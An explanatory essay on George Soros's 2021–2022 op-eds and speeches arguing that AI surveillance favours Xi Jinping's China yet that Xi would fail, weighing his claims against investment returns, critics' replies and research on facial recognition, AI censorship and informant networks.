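# George Soros on Xi Jinping's China and AI surveillance, 2021–2022

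## Open and closed societies, and the three op-eds of 2021

George Soros is a Hungarian-born American investor and philanthropist. Between August 2021 and May 2022, at the age of 91, he published three op-eds and gave two speeches about China under its leader, Xi Jinping. He argued that artificial intelligence helps repressive governments more than free ones, and that Xi, who in his view had gathered more personal data than any ruler before him, would still fail. The op-eds, which came first, are mostly about who was investing in China and whether American law should stop them, and Soros did not mention AI in any of them.

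Soros made his fortune running a hedge fund and in 1979 began giving it away through what became the Open Society Foundations, a network that funds human rights work in many countries. The name goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, Soros's mentor at the London School of Economics. In Soros's usage, the state's role in an open society is to protect the freedom of the individual, while the individual's role in a closed society is to serve the rulers of the state. Soros (2019), in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, added that in an open society the rule of law prevails over rule by a single person. Because these definitions depend on the purpose of the state, a country can have stock exchanges and private billionaires and still count as closed. Much of what Soros told investors in 2021 relies on this point.

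Soros's own dealings with China began in the 1980s. In October 1986 he opened the China Fund, a grant-making foundation that had complete autonomy on paper. By his account in the 2019 speech, opponents of reform accused Soros of working for the CIA, and the premier, Zhao Ziyang, protected himself by putting an official of the external security police in charge of the fund. Soros approved the change without understanding it. Applicants began to stay away, and he learned why only when a Chinese grantee visited him in New York. He closed the foundation in 1989, just before the Tiananmen Square massacre.

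Soros has written that he took up China again in 2013, when Xi became president, "as an outspoken opponent". That date looks early, because in the 2019 speech he said that only a year before he had still wanted China more deeply embedded in the institutions of global governance, and that Xi's conduct since then had changed his mind.

By January 2019, Soros was an opponent of Xi. He told his audience at Davos that machine learning and AI could give repressive regimes "instruments of control", which he called a "mortal danger" to open societies. Open societies have to regulate the companies that make such tools, he reasoned, while authoritarian governments can adopt them as national champions. He considered Xi the most dangerous opponent of open societies because China was the richest and most technically advanced authoritarian state. Soros placed his main hope in the Chinese people, especially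 the business community and officials willing to speak out against a ruler's mistakes. Two years later, Xi was tightening his control over that business community.

### Xi's position in 2021

Xi has led the Communist Party and its military commission since November 2012 and has been state president since March 2013. The post of party leader carries most of the power. China's constitution used to limit the president to two consecutive five-year terms, but the legislature removed the limit in March 2018. The party leader had no such written limit, only a recent custom of stepping down after two terms. In 2021 it was unclear whether Xi would break this custom at the party congress due in the autumn of 2022.

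Soros wrote in his op-eds that Xi intended in 2022 to exceed the term limits that Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, had established. This wording blurred the fact that China had already removed the written limit, as Soros himself had noted at Davos.

Meanwhile the government had begun cracking down on some of the country's largest private firms. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, dropped out of public view for a time. In the summer of 2021 regulators disciplined the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. They then barred companies from teaching school subjects for profit, which wrecked the business of several tutoring firms with American shareholders.

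### Three op-eds in four weeks

Soros offered a political explanation for all this in *Xi's Dictatorship Threatens the Chinese State*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 August 2021. He argued that Xi had many enemies in the political class and business and had to stop them from uniting before 2022. Xi's first task was therefore "to bring to heel anyone who is rich enough to exercise independent power". The actions against Ant, Didi and the tutoring firms were steps in that process, as was the case of Sun Dawu, a billionaire pig farmer whom a court had sentenced to 18 years in prison.

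Soros expected the campaign to damage the economy because Xi had revived a system in which a party representative sits in each large private company and outranks its president. Under that system, managers do better to wait for instructions than to try anything new. Soros also traced Xi's policies to a personal grudge against Deng over the treatment of Xi's father, but gave no source for this. In the same op-ed he discussed the social credit system and argued that Xi rules by intimidation, and he developed both points in 2022. The op-ed contains no demand for legislation.

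The demands began on 30 August, in the *Financial Times*. In *Investors in Xi's China Face a Rude Awakening* (2021), Soros warned that the property developer Evergrande might default and cause a crash. He also wrote that foreigners buying Chinese shares after the summer's fall were deceiving themselves, because Xi "regards all Chinese companies as instruments of a one-party state". His main example was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He wrote that the government had quietly taken a stake and one of three board seats there in April, which gave it first-hand access to the workings of a company with one of the world's largest troves of personal data.

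That account is partly right. Yang and Goh (2021) had reported for Reuters two weeks earlier that the state owned 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a domestic subsidiary that holds licences for the Chinese video app Douyin and the news service Toutiao. The stake was not in TikTok or the parent company. The state did have a board seat at the subsidiary, and Bloomberg News, in *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021), judged that it gave Beijing more "sway and insight". According to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, the state's director has a say over strategy, acquisitions and the pay of top executives, though some reports suggest that he rarely turns up. These powers over business decisions do not in themselves give Beijing access to users' records, and Soros offered no evidence that it had gained access through the seat.

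His claim about the general pattern was better supported. A state fund held a similar 1% stake in a unit of Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and had the right to name one of its three directors. Yang and Goh reported that the fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2016, had also invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk.

The rest of the August op-ed concerned American savers. Most large pension managers measure themselves against an index, a published list of shares with a fixed weight for each. One widely used index, MSCI's All Country World Index, includes Chinese firms. Soros put the amount held in funds that copy it at about $5 trillion. These funds must buy whatever the index contains, and managers who pick their own shares but are measured against it take a risk if they leave out the Chinese ones. As a result, people who had never chosen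 to invest in China owned shares in Chinese firms through their pensions.

Soros thought this was worst in funds sold as meeting environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. Alibaba and Tencent were among the ten largest companies in MSCI's ESG version of the index, and Chinese companies made up a third of a BlackRock ESG fund for emerging markets. Soros wrote that the indices had "effectively forced" hundreds of billions of American dollars into companies that answered to Xi. "Forced" is too strong, since a pension fund can choose another benchmark, but few savers would have known that. Soros asked Congress to pass a law requiring asset managers to invest only in companies whose governance was transparent and "aligned with stakeholders", and to apply the same rule to the benchmarks.

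The complaint about uninformed savers came up again in February 2025, when 17 state attorneys general accused BlackRock and five other firms of leaving essential facts out of what they told investors in funds with Chinese holdings. BlackRock said in its *Response to letter from Attorneys General on China Disclosures* (2025) that it was very clear about the risks and had updated its disclosures several times.

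*BlackRock's China Blunder* (2021), the last op-ed, appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 September and criticized the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock had just become the first foreign company to sell its own mutual funds to Chinese savers, and its research institute had advised investors to triple their holdings of Chinese assets. Soros called putting billions into China now a "tragic mistake". He argued that it would probably lose money for BlackRock's clients and, more important to him, would help prop up a regime "repressive at home and aggressive abroad". He now asked Congress to let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, limit the flow of funds to China outright.

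Soros conflated two flows of money. The new mutual fund raised 6.7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, from more than 111,000 investors, according to Fortune's *BlackRock's first China fund raises $1 billion* (2021), but it was a product for people in China, whose savings were already in the country. Only the advice to triple allocations could send foreign money to China, so only that advice fits his argument about national security.

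### The replies

A BlackRock spokesperson responded in a statement quoted in Fox Business's *BlackRock responds to Soros' criticism of its China investments*. The spokesperson said that the United States and China had traded more than $600 billion in goods and services in 2020, that most of the money BlackRock managed was for retirement, and that its clients wanted a broad range of investments, including in China. The firm also believed that it could help China with a "growing retirement crisis" and that integrated markets gave people and governments everywhere better access to capital. The spokesperson made a general case for cross-border investment but did not address Soros's claim that private companies in China were no longer private in any sense that should reassure an investor.

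Chinese officials were denying that claim. On the day the BlackRock op-ed appeared, Vice-Premier Liu He told a forum in Hebei that the policy of supporting private business had not changed and would not, as Chandler and Lau (2021) reported in *Foreign investors find Xi Jinping's "profound revolution" profoundly disturbing*.

The South China Morning Post column *George Soros, not BlackRock, is the one making a China blunder* argued that Soros had misread Chinese politics. It said that China was opening further to foreign investment despite confrontation from the West, and that its growing middle class would offer opportunities well into the future. Alex Lo, another columnist at the paper, preferred what he saw as BlackRock's greed to Soros's hypocrisy.

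The economist Michael Hudson defended the crackdown. In CounterPunch's *Soros' Dream* (2021), he wrote that what Soros called an attack on private enterprise was a cut in "rent-seeking and unearned income", meaning profits from owning something scarce rather than producing anything. He called a fall in house prices "just what is needed" to stop people from speculating in land. He also pointed out that the proposed law, as worded, would keep Americans out of much of their own stock market, because plenty of American companies are not aligned with their stakeholders either. A week later Soros asked for a power aimed at China by name, which avoids this problem. In *The Vocabulary of Neoliberal Diplomacy in Today's New Cold War* (2021), Hudson attributed the whole campaign to fury at losing the kind of easy money that Soros had made from the privatised Soviet Union.

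Hudson and Soros disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Yves Smith, introducing Hudson's comments in Naked Capitalism's *Michael Hudson v. George Soros on China's Rejection of "Market" Capitalism*, granted that Xi would not let investors, especially foreign ones, gain more influence over Chinese business. She said Soros's article would have been very useful had it stopped at that warning, which for an investor is most of his argument. They disagree more about whether Beijing needed the money. Hudson and Smith held that China creates its own credit and exports capital. If so, an American ban would achieve little. Soros could point to Chinese officials' efforts to calm foreign shareholders, which show that they minded the sell-off but are weak evidence that foreign money was sustaining the regime.

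The fiercest reply was *这个“全球经济恐怖分子”,正盯着中国!* ("This 'global economic terrorist' has his eye on China!"), published on 4 September in the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. It appeared two days before the BlackRock op-ed, so it was answering the earlier ones. Writing under pseudonyms, 叨叨姐 and 刀削面 introduced Soros with a string of insults, including "son of Satan". They accused him of sour grapes after losing money on Chinese shares, of using Human Rights Watch, which his foundations fund, to help drive down Chinese markets, and of conspiring with the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai to profit from the city's unrest. Asia Times noted that they gave no evidence for the story about Lai. The Chinese state had not officially labelled Soros a terrorist, and Logically Facts later traced a viral claim that it had done so back to this opinion piece.

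The remark about shares had some basis. Soros wrote in August that he no longer took part in financial markets, but his firm, Soros Fund Management, did. It had been a notable investor in Didi and had bought into other Chinese companies in the spring of 2021, then sold many of these holdings, according to finews.asia's *George Soros Launches Media Offensive Against China's President*. The sales are as consistent with Soros following his own advice as with the sour-grapes explanation.

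### Did BlackRock's clients lose money?

Soros made one forecast that anyone can check. The figures below come from MSCI's (2026) factsheet for its China index and are in US dollars with dividends included. The totals in the last row compound the factsheet's annual averages.

| Return (%) | China | Emerging markets | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −21.9 | −20.1 | −18.4 |
| 2023 | −11.2 | +9.8 | +22.2 |
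| 2024 | +19.4 | +7.5 | +17.5 |
| 2025 | +31.2 | +33.6 | +22.3 |
| January–September 2026 | −11.9 | +23.4 | +13.0 |
| Five years to 30 September 2026, total | about −10 | about +53 | about +73 |

An investor who bought the Chinese market in late September 2021 and held on had lost about a tenth of the money five years later, while the same sum invested across the world's markets had grown by nearly three quarters. The loss grew in the autumn of 2026, and by 13 November BlackRock's index fund for China, iShares MSCI China, was down 17.6% for the year.

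Clients who paid BlackRock to choose the shares could do even worse. One yuan-hedged share class of BlackRock's *BGF China Fund* lost about 33% from September 2021 to September 2026, based on compounded yearly results, while the fund's benchmark lost about 9%. Fees and the currency hedge probably explain some of the gap. This fund is for investors outside China and is older than the one whose launch provoked Soros.

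So his forecast about the money was right for anyone who bought when he wrote and stayed in. A buyer who waited until September 2023 was up by about a third three years later, though still far behind the world index. The figures support his forecast better than his reasons for it. In 2022 shares fell almost as far everywhere else, and China's separate slump in 2023 followed a property bust and nearly three years of pandemic controls as well as the campaign against private firms. That campaign also didn't destroy every company it hit. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, was among the ten biggest holdings of BlackRock's China fund in October 2026.

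## What Soros argued in the Hoover and Davos speeches of 2022

Soros again raised AI in his case against Xi on 31 January 2022, four days before the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing. He was opening an online panel on the hard choices that China posed for democracies, hosted by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. After his keynote, Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and Oriana Skylar Mastro, a scholar of the Chinese military, continued the discussion, according to the Hoover Institution's *China on the Eve of the Winter Olympics* (2022). Most China watchers thought that Xi would easily extend his rule, as Financial Advisor's *Soros Says China's Real Estate Crisis, Omicron Threaten Xi's Rule* (2022) noted. In *George Soros on China* (2022), the published text of the speech, Soros tried to explain why they might be wrong.

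Soros gave the second speech on 24 May, at the dinner he customarily hosts during the World Economic Forum in Davos. It was his first speech there since January 2020. Most of the half-hour address was about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun three months earlier. Euronews nevertheless led with the claim about AI, while Quartz didn't mention AI. Chappatta (2022), in *George Soros warns 'civilization may not survive' Putin's war*, recognised a theme from the Davos speech of 2019. In the Davos text (2022), Soros reused the Hoover passage on AI almost word for word, so the two speeches make the same argument with different examples.

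### The asymmetry claim

In each speech, Soros posed a question and gave AI as part of the answer. At Hoover he asked why American superiority, which nobody questioned when he took up political philanthropy in the 1980s, was now in doubt. At Davos he asked why repressive regimes had been gaining on open societies since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Soros said that AI is "particularly good at producing instruments of control", which help repressive regimes and endanger open societies. He therefore called its effect "asymmetric" in practice, though he considered AI neutral in theory because people can use it for good or bad.

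He supported this first with business history. He said that AI and the big technology platforms grew up together, and that the platforms became so powerful that they have no competitors except one another. China then turned its platforms into national champions, he argued, while the United States hesitated because it worried about the freedom of the individual. In 2019 he had credited this Chinese policy with helping some state-owned companies to overtake multinational giants. His case for China's advantage depends on this difference in policy, because the companies he named at Hoover were Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon, all of them American, and their rise alone would be a reason to expect American strength.

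The step is hard to reconcile with what Soros had written six months earlier about Xi humbling Alibaba and Didi, and with his claim elsewhere in the Hoover speech that party control had undermined the dynamism of private firms. The claims are compatible if a company can serve the security police well while innovating poorly. Soros did not say this, and if it is true, China's advantage should shrink as its companies fall behind.

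Soros also based his argument on the pandemic, which he said had legitimised the use of personal data for public control. At Davos he conceded that the tools were "really useful in dealing with the virus". He gave no example, but the obvious one is China's health code, a green, yellow or red status on a phone that determined where a person could go. Democracies also traced infections by phone, so the pandemic would favour repressive states in particular only if they kept using personal data for control after the emergency while other countries did so less. Soros did not argue that this would happen.

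Soros did not explain in the speeches how AI would produce the asymmetric effect he claimed. He described what AI does for a state that wants to watch its people, but left out the other half of the comparison, which is what it does for people who want to organise, publish or check on their government. His definitions suggest part of a reason. If individuals exist to serve the rulers, a tool for watching them is simply useful, whereas a state that exists to protect their freedom puts that freedom at risk by using the same tool. That would explain why a given instrument of control does more harm in an open society, but not why AI should produce such instruments more readily than it produces anything else. Soros's whole claim rests on this last premise, which he asserted without evidence.

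Soros had been more specific in 2018 when, as he recalled a year later, he warned of an alliance between authoritarian states and "data rich IT monopolies" in which corporate surveillance would feed state surveillance. This was at least one way private data could strengthen a dictator, but he did not return to it in 2022. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, similarly concludes that open societies are at a disadvantage, but attributes this to the lack of any authority able to control the AI models themselves.

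### Why Xi does not benefit

Soros argued that AI helps dictators, but he said at Hoover that Xi was not bound to succeed, even though he collects personal data on his citizens "more aggressively than any other ruler in history". At Davos he said that Xi's China "ought to benefit from these developments" but did not.

Soros's fragility claim is that surveillance protects Xi from rivals but not from his own errors. He did not say in either speech that the technology malfunctions, that cameras miss people or that algorithms pick out the wrong ones. Taken literally, his Davos wording means that the most aggressive collector of data in history gets no benefit from AI, which contradicts his preceding claim that AI helps repressive regimes. He cannot have meant this, because later in the same speech he described a considerable benefit when he said that nobody dares to attack Xi directly, since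 Xi "has centralized all the instruments of surveillance and repression in his own hands".

Soros attributed the errors to fear of Xi. He said at Hoover that Xi "rules by intimidation" and that nobody dares to tell him what he does not want to hear, so the gap between Xi's beliefs and reality keeps growing. Soros had made the same point in August 2021, when he wrote that Xi had made yes-men of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. State television had shown its members repeating an oath of loyalty after Xi.

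In most of the Hoover speech, Soros listed the troubles that had followed, giving the most space to property. Buyers in China start paying for apartments before they are built, and local governments get most of their revenue from selling land, so the system depended on credit and rising prices. By June 2021 residential land cost over 30% more than a year earlier, and the boom made up nearly 30% of the economy. The authorities then ordered banks not to increase lending for housing. Evergrande, the most indebted developer, could not meet its obligations, its unpaid subcontractors stopped work, and buyers began to fear that they would never get their homes. Soros expected falling prices to turn many people with savings in property against Xi.

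Soros's account of how the policy backfired is coherent, but it does not illustrate the problem of fear. In it, the authorities noticed the boom and acted on it, perhaps too late, and nothing suggests that frightened officials had kept the figures from Xi.

He also said, citing unnamed experts, that China's true population was about 130 million below the official 1.4 billion. He used this figure to predict labour shortages and a deeper property slump. It would have been more useful in his main argument, but he did not make that connection. If the figure is right, a state that watches its people more aggressively than any before it has either miscounted them by almost a tenth or knowingly published a false count.

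Soros thought Covid might be "Xi Jinping's undoing". China was following zero-Covid, the policy of stopping every outbreak by mass testing, quarantine and lockdown, but the Omicron variant spread too easily for it to work. Soros said Xi persisted because of a "guilty secret": China's vaccines had been made for the original strain from Wuhan, and Xi could not admit this while he was waiting for a third term. This was a strange secret, because every vaccine in wide use in January 2022, including the American ones, had been made for that strain. Soros had made a better point in August 2021, when he wrote that Sinopharm's vaccine performed worse than its competitors.

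The larger difficulty is that Xi must have known about the weakness of the vaccines if he was hiding it from the public as a guilty secret. Somebody had told him, so his error cannot have come from subordinates who were too frightened to speak. Soros had moved from describing a ruler who does not hear of his mistakes to describing one who hears of them but cannot admit them. At Davos he said outright that Xi would never reverse course "because he can't admit a mistake". Either kind of ruler may persist in a bad policy, but braver advisers would help only the one who is uninformed.

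Soros's evidence for a revolt inside the party has a similar flaw. He said that followers of Deng's ideas, who want a greater role for private enterprise, were attacking Xi so sharply that the quarrel had reached "various party publications", but he didn't name any rivals or publications. If such articles did appear, they are some evidence of dissent, but Xi could also use them to learn what his critics think.

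Near the end of the Hoover speech, Soros said of Xi, "He tried to impose total control but he failed." At Davos in January 2020, he had said that Xi was eager to use AI "to achieve total control over his people" (Burton and Porzecanski, 2020, *George Soros In His Own Words*). But the failures he listed in 2022 were Xi's loss of control over house prices and a virus, neither of which responds to intimidation. Soros gave no evidence that AI had failed to control people.

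### Whether the two claims are consistent

Soros came closest to joining the two claims in the August 2021 op-ed, in a passage on the social credit system. This is a set of government records, blacklists and local schemes that reward or penalise firms and people for their conduct. Soros imagined something more unified. In 2019 he had described a central database that algorithms would use to judge whether each person posed a threat to the one-party state, and had said that the system, once operational, would give Xi total control over the people. He was disturbed that many Chinese people liked the system, which he said gave them free social services and guidance on how to stay out of trouble.

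Soros wrote in the op-ed that Xi's regime "would become much more secure" if Xi could perfect the system and also assure a steadily rising standard of living. He thought Xi was bound to run into difficulties "on both counts".

Soros's argument implies that the regime needs both surveillance and prosperity. He had said in 2019 that China's unspoken social contract was built on rising living standards, so a ruler who wrecks the economy breaks that contract however much data he holds. On this reading, AI can help repressive regimes in general, but Xi is wasting that help by damaging the economy.

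But Soros defended only half of the forecast. The history that follows in the op-ed, about Deng's reforms and Xi's campaign against private wealth, gives reasons to expect a weaker economy but no reason to think the social credit system would disappoint. He did not mention the system in the 2022 speeches, though he spent much of the Hoover speech on the economy.

A formal model shows how the two claims could support each other. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper on "degenerate autocracy", starts from the idea that repression reduces the immediate threat to a regime but raises the dictator's future stakes. With more to lose, the dictator cares more about subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes a wrong decision more likely. The dictator in the model is rational but still ends up in an "informational bubble". Soros's account differs slightly, in that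 capable people keep quiet out of fear, but in both accounts the means of staying safe from rivals make mistakes more likely. The model shows that the claims are compatible, but not that they are true of Xi.

Soros never considered the objection that surveillance is also a source of information. A ruler whose officials lie to him might learn about discontent from the data, and in that case better AI would repair some of the damage done by fear. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) take the opposite view in *Spirals of Delusion*. In a passage quoted by MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, they argue that AI can undermine autocratic regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". This goes further than Soros, who attributed the delusion to frightened people and not to the machines.

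Even if both claims hold, the argument lacks a step. A ruler loses his position over errors only if somebody can act on them, and Soros had just said that the instruments of control stop anyone from doing so. Xi could therefore do great damage to China and stay in office. At Davos Soros declared him "bound to fail" without distinguishing the failure of his policies from the loss of his power. He drew that distinction the following February, after Xi had secured the third term. In *Remarks Delivered at the 2023 Munich Security Conference* (2023) he said that Xi was likely to remain in power in the short term because he firmly controlled "all the instruments of repression", though not for life. This claim is easier to defend, but by making it Soros conceded that repression could, for the time being, keep Xi in power despite his mistakes.

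### What changed between January and May

In the Hoover speech, Soros called Xi the greatest threat to open societies and treated an invasion of Ukraine as a choice that Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, had yet to make. In the Davos speech in May, he described both Russia and China as threats and extended his claim about fragility to cover both rulers. He said they rule by intimidation, "and as a consequence they make mind-boggling mistakes".

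Putin fits the claim better than Xi does. Soros said that Putin expected Russian-speaking Ukrainians to welcome his army as liberators, and that his soldiers carried dress uniforms for a victory parade. Honest subordinates might have corrected that false belief. Soros gave AI as part of the reason repressive regimes were on the rise, but he didn't mention any use of it when he described Putin's rule and his war.

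Soros also changed his evidence against Xi. He dropped the population figures, mentioned the property crisis only in passing, and now called zero-Covid Xi's "worst mistake". He said that the lockdowns had put the economy into free fall since March and that forcing people in Shanghai into makeshift quarantine centres had driven the city "to the verge of open rebellion".

Soros counted Xi's support for Putin as a new error. When the two men met on 4 February, at the opening of the Olympics, they declared that their cooperation had "no limits". Soros said that Putin told Xi there of a "special military operation" and that Xi approved but asked him to wait until the Games were over. He gave no source for this, and he also called it unclear whether Xi knew that Putin was planning a full-scale attack. If Xi did not know, Putin had misled him, and his own officials' fear need not explain his ignorance.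 Soros added that American and British military experts had certainly warned their Chinese counterparts. He did not pursue the question of whether anyone passed the warning up to Xi, which would have directly tested the fragility claim.

Soros closed the Hoover speech by hoping for a successor to Xi who would be "less repressive at home and more peaceful abroad", and urged open societies to do everything in their power to encourage China in that direction. At Davos, he instead called for defeating Putin as soon as possible.

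### The essay of June 2023

A year later Soros returned to AI, with less emphasis on China. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of the technology. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, published on 6 June 2023, Soros named AI as the main source of the world's troubles, ahead of climate change and the war in Ukraine. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods.

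He repeated the asymmetry claim more strongly, without the remark that AI is neutral in theory. He wrote that nobody can predict where AI will lead, but "we can be sure of one thing": it helps closed societies and poses a mortal threat to open ones. His reason was again that AI is particularly good at producing instruments of control, the premise that had needed support in 2022.

Soros also described one concrete danger to open societies from within. AI is good at producing disinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), and he expected it to play a dangerous part in the 2024 American election. He thought AI needed regulation, and that the rules had to be enforceable worldwide because anyone who evaded them would gain an unfair advantage. But he considered global rules unattainable because open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why.

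Soros did not repeat the fragility claim. He wrote that China was in economic decline, but concluded that this might make Xi more willing to reach an accommodation with the United States. In 2022 he had weighed the dictator's mistakes against the dictator's technology, but now he wrote of AI that he did not know "how it can be stopped".

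## Whether AI surveillance makes the Chinese regime more secure

Soros asserted that AI strengthens repressive governments but did not show that it had strengthened China's. Researchers who have looked for evidence have reached different conclusions, partly because they study different tools. Matching a face on camera to a police file is much easier than predicting who will protest next month.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

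The best evidence for Soros's side comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a paper by four economists. It examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. Comparing places with and without the technology would not answer the second question, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras and many protests might have had even more protests without the cameras.

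The economists used a global news database to identify 9,267 episodes of protest, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to police contracts with facial-recognition firms by quarter and prefecture (the level of government below the province). Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. A year after buying it, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

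To estimate how police facial recognition affected later unrest, the economists used the weather, which influences whether people go out but is beyond police control. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. The economists then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

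An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures typically differ) in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and surveillance cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI contracts with public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests.

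This is a serious result, but it has limits. Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random, so a prefecture that made them may also have discouraged protest in other ways. The economists checked several of these, including police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none explained the result. The estimate is also imprecise, passing only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance in two of their four main versions. They left out the few national-level events, and their data end in 2020, so the study covers ordinary local unrest and not a nationwide crisis. They describe AI as only "a component of China's coercive capacity" and do not credit it with most of the country's stability.

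Beraja and colleagues also looked at whether companies that serve the police innovate less, as Soros's remarks about party control would suggest. They followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. The increase included products for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer.

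Working for the police seems to have helped companies in this industry make other products. But the economists counted new products and major upgrades, and they acknowledge that most of these are small inventions.

None of this tests Soros's asymmetry claim, because the study includes no democracy to compare with China. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from democracies and autocracies, including the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary strongly with the type of regime, but they found features such as pooling administrative data for law enforcement in both. If they are right, the asymmetry depends more on what stops a government from misusing AI than on the technology itself.

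### Censorship and the courts

Chinese authorities have expanded their use of AI well beyond facial recognition since 2020. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now performs much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance profit by selling smaller firms tools that make censorship cheaper.

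AI is also changing policing and the courts. In 2023, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district asked suppliers for software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system from the company iFlyTek that reviews evidence and advises on whether to arrest a suspect. Defence lawyers cannot inspect the system's data or algorithms. The city has also added language models that recommend sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why and file a form.

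It is harder to say how much more secure this makes the regime. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so prosecutors had little need for AI to win their cases. Ryan and colleagues concede that AI in the justice system worsens existing threats but does not clearly create new ones. They add that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing.

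The case is stronger for censorship, where AI saves labour. But the institute's review of more than 100 job advertisements found that companies still want human censors with "political acumen" who can recognise satire and coded speech. Ryan and colleagues expect this need to shrink as the technology improves.

### Informants and party organisation

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks the attention to technology is misplaced. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he used local government yearbooks to work out how China's surveillance system operates. He told China Leadership Monitor that "the backbone of the system actually is labor and organization".

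Pei estimates that China has between 9.8 million and 15.4 million general informants, or about one person in a hundred, and that most of them work without pay. The party can recruit on this scale because it has cells throughout society and influence over people's careers. It therefore needs few secret police. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would have 8.5 million, but its entire uniformed police force is about 2 million.

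Minxin Pei estimates that between 7.3 million and 12.7 million people are on the two main watch lists. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on their whereabouts, and around politically sensitive dates five people may watch a single target. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei explains that a mask can defeat a camera and aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, but people don't know which of their colleagues are informants.

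Only about 3% of what the general informants report concerns political enemies. The rest is about what is going on in society, so local officials can learn of discontent even when people are afraid to complain openly. However, this information may not reach Xi.

Pei's sources may tilt his conclusion toward human labour. Yearbooks contain figures about people, while the system's technical details are secret, and he admits that "we really do not know much" about how the high-tech part works. He also told Cheung that technology makes China's system much more powerful than East Germany's, so his disagreement with Beraja and colleagues is mostly about emphasis. Their finding that police hired fewer officers after buying AI suggests that machines can replace some of the labour he describes.

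Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, expects machines to replace much more of the human work in China's surveillance system. In Weber (2025), *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, he accepts that the system still depends on people to knock on doors. Robots also cannot yet arrest anyone. But police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot in March 2025, and Lenovo is supplying two cities with AI that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them.

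Weber also describes how surveillance could inform a ruler whose officials lie to him. Senior leaders can see pictures from cameras without relying on local officials, who would play down a riot to protect their careers.

Weber's own example gives a reason to doubt that surveillance makes the regime more secure. In the autumn of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had weeks to watch the rides through cameras and drones, but they misjudged what they saw. The number of riders surprised them, and in early November they abruptly shut the rides down.

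### How repression spoils the data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could reinforce a dictator's delusions, but they did not test the idea. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested a closely related idea. A censorship program learns from past posts which kinds of writing are politically sensitive. People who fear punishment avoid writing the posts that censors most want to catch, so the program has few examples of them to learn from. Researchers call this the "authoritarian data problem".

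Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, according to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start to write what they had kept to themselves, and the model's training data contains few posts like these.

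Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, because they had the same gap. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably, because people there wrote more freely. Chinese censors can thus benefit from speech they cannot censor. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly, so that they do not teach the censors the coded language people use at home. Law also notes that foreign posts are only a partial substitute, because political slang inside China is so different.

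Yang's finding supports something like the fragility claim better than anything Soros offered. In both accounts, fear deprives the state of information it needs. But the finding concerns censorship. It is weak evidence about the cameras that Beraja and colleagues studied, because cameras can record people's faces even when they keep their opinions to themselves. The problem may also be smaller for newer language models, since developers train them on text from many countries.

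For public chatbots, however, a 2025 Chinese national standard calls for developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or undesirable. A company could presumably still train a separate censorship tool on that material.

### The calibration dilemma

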